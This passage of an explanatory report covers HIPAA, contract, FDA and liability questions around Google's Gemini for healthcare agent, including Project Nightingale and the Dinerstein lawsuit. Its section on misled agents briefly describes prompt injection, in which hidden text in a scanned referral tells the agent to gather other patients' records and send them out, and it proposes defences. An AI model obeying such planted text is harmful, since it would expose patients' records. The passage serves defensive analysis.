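Under HIPAA, a company that handles patient data for a provider or payer is a business associate. HHS's *Cloud Computing* explains that this applies even to a cloud company that stores only encrypted records and has no key to read them. The hospital and the company must sign a business associate agreement, which limits what the company may do with the data. The company is also directly liable under HIPAA if it uses the data in ways the agreement doesn't allow, fails to protect it or fails to report a breach.

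The hospital still has to analyse the risks itself. It can't rely on a certificate because, as Google Cloud tells its customers, HHS recognises no certification for HIPAA compliance.

Under Google Cloud's standard agreement, Google may use patient data only as its contracts with the customer allow, for the proper administration of its own business, or as the law requires. Google must report breaches promptly and, where feasible, return or destroy the data when the contract ends. The customer alone is responsible for using the service in a way that complies with HIPAA.

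The agreement covers only the products on Google's list. In September that list included Gemini Enterprise, but Google had not yet launched Gemini for healthcare. Google's general terms for previews are also surprisingly strict:

- Customers should not put regulated data, such as patient records, into a preview unless Google says they may, according to Google Cloud's *Service Terms*.
- Customers may use AI previews only for evaluation and testing, and may not disclose the output to third parties, unless Google permits it in writing, according to Google Cloud's *Additional Terms for Generative AI Preview Products*.

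Read literally, the second rule would bar a hospital from sending an insurer a request the agent had drafted. Gemini for healthcare is not among the exceptions Google lists. Google has presumably given its launch customers separate permission, since the product is of little use without patient records, but it does not appear to have published those terms. In 2023, Google Cloud barred customers from using its health AI previews in clinical practice. A hospital that joins this preview should get written permission to use patient data and to use the results in patient care.

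### How much of the chart the agent may use

HIPAA's minimum-necessary rule also requires reasonable efforts to limit the data to what a task needs. The rule applies to payment, including prior authorization, but not when a provider requests records from another provider to treat a patient, so the woman's spine specialist can ask for her full hospital chart.

For her MRI request, the insurer needs her symptoms, examination findings and physiotherapy dates, but not a note about depression from six years ago. An agent that attached the whole chart to save time would probably break the rule.

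It is harder to say how much the agent may read to find those facts, because the physiotherapy dates could be in almost any note. A careful skill would start with recent notes from the spine and physiotherapy clinics and widen the search only if those notes don't contain all the facts. The nurse's permissions limit what the agent can read, but they may allow far more than one request needs.

### When another company's model reads the chart

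If a hospital picks a model from Anthropic or OpenAI, its legal position depends on where the model runs. If Google runs the model on its own servers and doesn't give the developer access to the request, the patient data stays with Google. If the request goes to the developer's servers, the developer generally becomes a business associate too and needs a suitable contract.

Google's standard agreement makes Google as responsible for its subcontractors' work as for its own, but it does not cover data that a customer handles in third-party applications. A hospital therefore has to find out whether each outside model and partner tool, such as ASCO's agent, counts as Google's subcontractor or as a separate supplier. Google does not appear to have published this information for Gemini for healthcare.

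The GoodRx price search does not need the patient's name, so a hospital should check that the agent leaves it out. In 2023 GoodRx agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty after the Federal Trade Commission accused it of sharing users' health information with advertising companies, including Google and Facebook.

Responsibility for errors can be divided between Google and a vendor whose product uses Gemini. Altera, a health records vendor, sells a scribe that sends patient data to Gemini. Altera's *TWEHR Note Ambient Listening Specific Terms* (2025) state that customers accept Google's business associate agreement by using the scribe, and that this agreement may divide risk differently from Altera's own. Altera gives no warranty for Google's software. A clinic that uses the scribe therefore has contracts with both companies, and Altera's warranty may not cover an error caused by Gemini.

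### What a customer can verify about training

Google Cloud promises that patient data "is never used to train Google's foundation models", the large general models behind its products. The Next Web's *Google Cloud launches Gemini for healthcare to take on hospital paperwork* (2026) reports the same promise for customer data in the new product. Such a promise is normal for business software. An interviewee in HealthTech's *How Business Associate Agreement Terms Apply to Google's Generative AI* (2026) says that consumer AI tools, especially free ones, may instead train on whatever a user enters.

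The promise covers Google's foundation models but does not bind Anthropic or OpenAI, so a customer that uses their models needs the same commitment from them. It also does not cover smaller models and search tools that Google might improve with customers' data, although the business associate agreement limits those uses too.

A hospital can read its contract and check its own logs for which records the agent opened. It can also ask for reports from the independent auditors that Google Cloud's *HIPAA Overview Guide* mentions. Those auditors check whether Google meets security and privacy standards, which is different from tracing what data went into a model. HHS may inspect Google's internal records on patient data, but the standard agreement doesn't give the hospital that right.

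Customers therefore have to take most of the promise on trust. Google has strong reasons to keep it, because secretly training on patient records would break its contracts, probably violate HIPAA and drive away hospitals.

### Project Nightingale

Google's best-known dispute over patient data began in November 2019, when the Wall Street Journal revealed Project Nightingale. Ascension, a large Catholic hospital chain, was moving its records to Google's cloud, and Google was building a tool to search them. The records covered tens of millions of patients and included names and dates of birth. Some Google employees could see the data, and Ascension had not told its patients or doctors about the project.

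Critics argued that patients should have had a say. Google and Ascension replied that they had signed a business associate agreement and that HIPAA allowed the work. Google also said it would not combine the records with its consumer data. HHS opened an inquiry but does not appear to have announced any violation or penalty. The companies continued the work, and clinicians later tested the search tool under the name Care Studio.

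Gemini for healthcare has the same legal basis as Project Nightingale: Google handles identifiable records on a hospital's behalf, and the law does not require the hospital to ask its patients. Unlike with Project Nightingale, the launch customers are public. Gupta said in TechRadar's *Humans will do high-touch, empathetic, clinical judgment-type work* that Google neither has nor wants access to people's personal records. But the agent can't summarise a chart without processing it on some company's computers, and HHS's rules for cloud companies apply whether or not anyone at Google views the chart.

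### The University of Chicago lawsuit

The other dispute was about research. Google and the University of Chicago's hospitals began working together in 2016 to train software that would predict patients' health, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Appeals court rejects data privacy lawsuit against UChicago Medicine, Google*. The university removed names and other identifying details from patients' records before sharing them with Google.

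Matt Dinerstein, a former patient, sued both organisations in 2019. He argued that the records were not really anonymous, because they included dates of care and Google had other data to compare them with. He alleged that Google apps on his phone had collected his location during his hospital stays (US District Court for the Northern District of Illinois, *Dinerstein v. Google and University of Chicago*, 2020). He also alleged that other hospitals had refused to give Google such data (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Update from LitLand*, 2019).

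Dinerstein was in hospital from 4 to 7 June 2015 and again from 25 to 27 June. Suppose, for illustration, that 40 patients shared the dates of his first stay. Probably none of the other 39 also shared the dates of his second, so location data from a phone that was at the hospital for both stays could be matched to a single record.

He did not allege that Google had identified him, and its contract with the university prohibited that. The district court dismissed the case in 2020. In July 2023 the appeals court upheld the dismissal because he had not plausibly alleged an injury and so lacked standing, the right to bring the case. Morgan Lewis' *Privacy Class Action Against Google, University of Chicago Medical Center Rejected* (2023) calls the ruling a major win for privacy compliance officers. But the appeals court did not decide whether the records were anonymous enough.

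Google does not appear to have said that either dispute led it to change its practices. But its current promise on training rules out using customers' charts as it used Chicago's, unless a hospital agrees to a separate research project. HIPAA's limits generally do not apply to properly anonymised data, so a hospital should also check whether its contract lets Google anonymise records for Google's own purposes. Google's standard agreement does not expressly give it that right.

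### When a summary counts as a medical device

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some software as a medical device and can require evidence that it is safe and effective before a company sells it. The 21st Century Cures Act exempts software that supports clinicians' decisions if it meets four conditions. FDA's current guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), explains how the agency interprets those conditions. It replaced a 2022 version that critics thought went beyond the law, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026).

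The table applies the conditions to two of the product's tasks: the visit summary that flags naproxen alongside apixaban, and a treatment recommendation from ASCO's agent for the woman whose breast cancer has returned.

| Condition | Visit summary | Cancer treatment recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| The software does not analyse medical images or signals | Met if the agent reads reports, not scans | Met if it reads the pathology report, not the slide |
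| It displays or analyses medical information | Met | Met |
| It supports a health professional's decisions | Met | Met |
| The professional can independently review the basis for its advice | Probably met if each finding has a source | Met only if the oncologist can see the guideline and the facts behind the advice |

The fourth condition matters most. If the Gemini agent sent ASCO's agent the older of two biopsy results, the oncologist would need to see which biopsy the advice was based on. A recommendation with only a link to the guideline would hide the mistake. The FDA also wants software to show users when data is missing, so a notice that the agent couldn't open a hospital's chart would help Google meet the condition.

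ASCO's agent might recommend only one treatment. According to ArentFox Schiff's *FDA Issues Updated Guidance on Low-Risk General Wellness Devices*, the FDA now says it will not enforce its medical device rules against software that gives a single recommendation if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

Both tasks therefore probably fall outside FDA review. So do the insurance skills, because the Cures Act separately exempts administrative software for claims and benefits. However, a skill that a customer writes itself could fall under FDA review. For example, if a hospital taught the agent to detect a dangerous rhythm in a heart trace, that skill would fail the first condition.

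An exemption does not mean that the FDA has found the summaries accurate. The fourth condition concerns what the software is intended to let clinicians do, and research on automation bias suggests they may not do it. Outside tests could help fill that gap, but Google's standard terms make them harder. Customers may run benchmark tests but may not let a third party run them. They may publish the results only if they include everything needed to repeat the test, which is difficult when the test uses real patients' charts. A hospital that wants a university to evaluate the agent should negotiate these terms before signing.

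### Stolen accounts and misled agents

An agent that can read widely makes a stolen password more dangerous. A nurse might open 30 charts in a 12-hour shift. If an agent took five seconds per chart, a thief using the nurse's account could collect 8,640 in the same time. A limit of 60 charts an hour would cut that to 720, and an automatic block after 100 unusual requests would cut it further. (These numbers are invented.)

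A document can also mislead an agent, because language models do not always distinguish information from instructions. A scanned referral might contain hidden text telling the agent to gather other patients' records and put them in a message. Read-only access does not prevent this leak if the agent can also send e-mail or call outside tools.

Hospitals can reduce both risks by limiting the agent to patients on the user's schedule, with a recorded override for emergencies, and by requiring a person to approve any message sent outside the organisation. Agents that work overnight should have their own accounts with narrow access. Google's HIPAA guide advises customers to control such accounts tightly, keep long-term copies of audit logs and review them regularly.

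Logs help the hospital stop a theft and work out whose records the thief saw, though they don't prevent the theft from starting. HIPAA generally requires a hospital to tell affected patients within 60 days of discovering a breach. With good logs it might need to write to 100 people, when it might otherwise have to notify everyone whose chart the account could have opened.

### Who answers for a wrong summary

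Suppose the agent misses the hospital chart that lists the woman's apixaban, and nobody at the spine clinic asks her about blood thinners. The specialist gives the injection, she bleeds around her spinal cord, and her leg is permanently weak.

She would probably sue the specialist and the clinic. A court would ask whether the specialist acted as a reasonably careful doctor would have. Because doctors normally ask about blood thinners before this injection, it would be a weak defence to say that the summary didn't mention them. The case would be much closer if the missing fact were something doctors don't usually ask about, buried in a 600-page chart.

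The health system that runs the clinic is generally legally responsible for its employees' negligence. It could also be at fault itself if it never tested the agent, ignored reports of missing records or gave nurses too little time to check summaries.

A claim against Google would be harder. Courts have disagreed about when software counts as a product subject to strict liability for defects, and Google could argue that it sold a tool for professionals who were supposed to check the results. HIPAA does not let individuals sue, and Google's business associate agreement gives rights only to Google and its customer, so the patient couldn't rely on either.

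The health system might try to recover some of its costs from Google. Under the standard preview terms, Google provides the software "as is" and limits its liability to $25,000, or less if the main contract sets a lower limit. If the woman won $2 million, Google's $25,000 would cover at most 1.25% of the award. The main contract may exempt injuries caused by negligence from such limits, and large customers may have negotiated better terms. The limits bind only the customer, so they wouldn't stop the patient from suing Google.

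No US court appears to have decided who pays when an AI chart summary injures a patient. The suits over nH Predict concern insurance coverage, not mistakes in a clinician's summary. The nearest public case may be an advertising dispute that the Texas attorney general settled in 2024 with Pieces Technologies, whose AI summarised charts for several Texas hospitals. The state alleged that Pieces had misled hospitals by advertising a rate of less than one severe hallucination per 100,000. Pieces denied wrongdoing and agreed to disclose how it measured accuracy.

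If a case does reach court, the evidence may be hard to reconstruct, because the chart will have changed and Google may have updated the model. A hospital should keep a copy of each summary as the clinician saw it, with the model version, the records the agent searched and the sources the clinician opened. This evidence could show whether the agent missed the apixaban or the specialist overlooked it.
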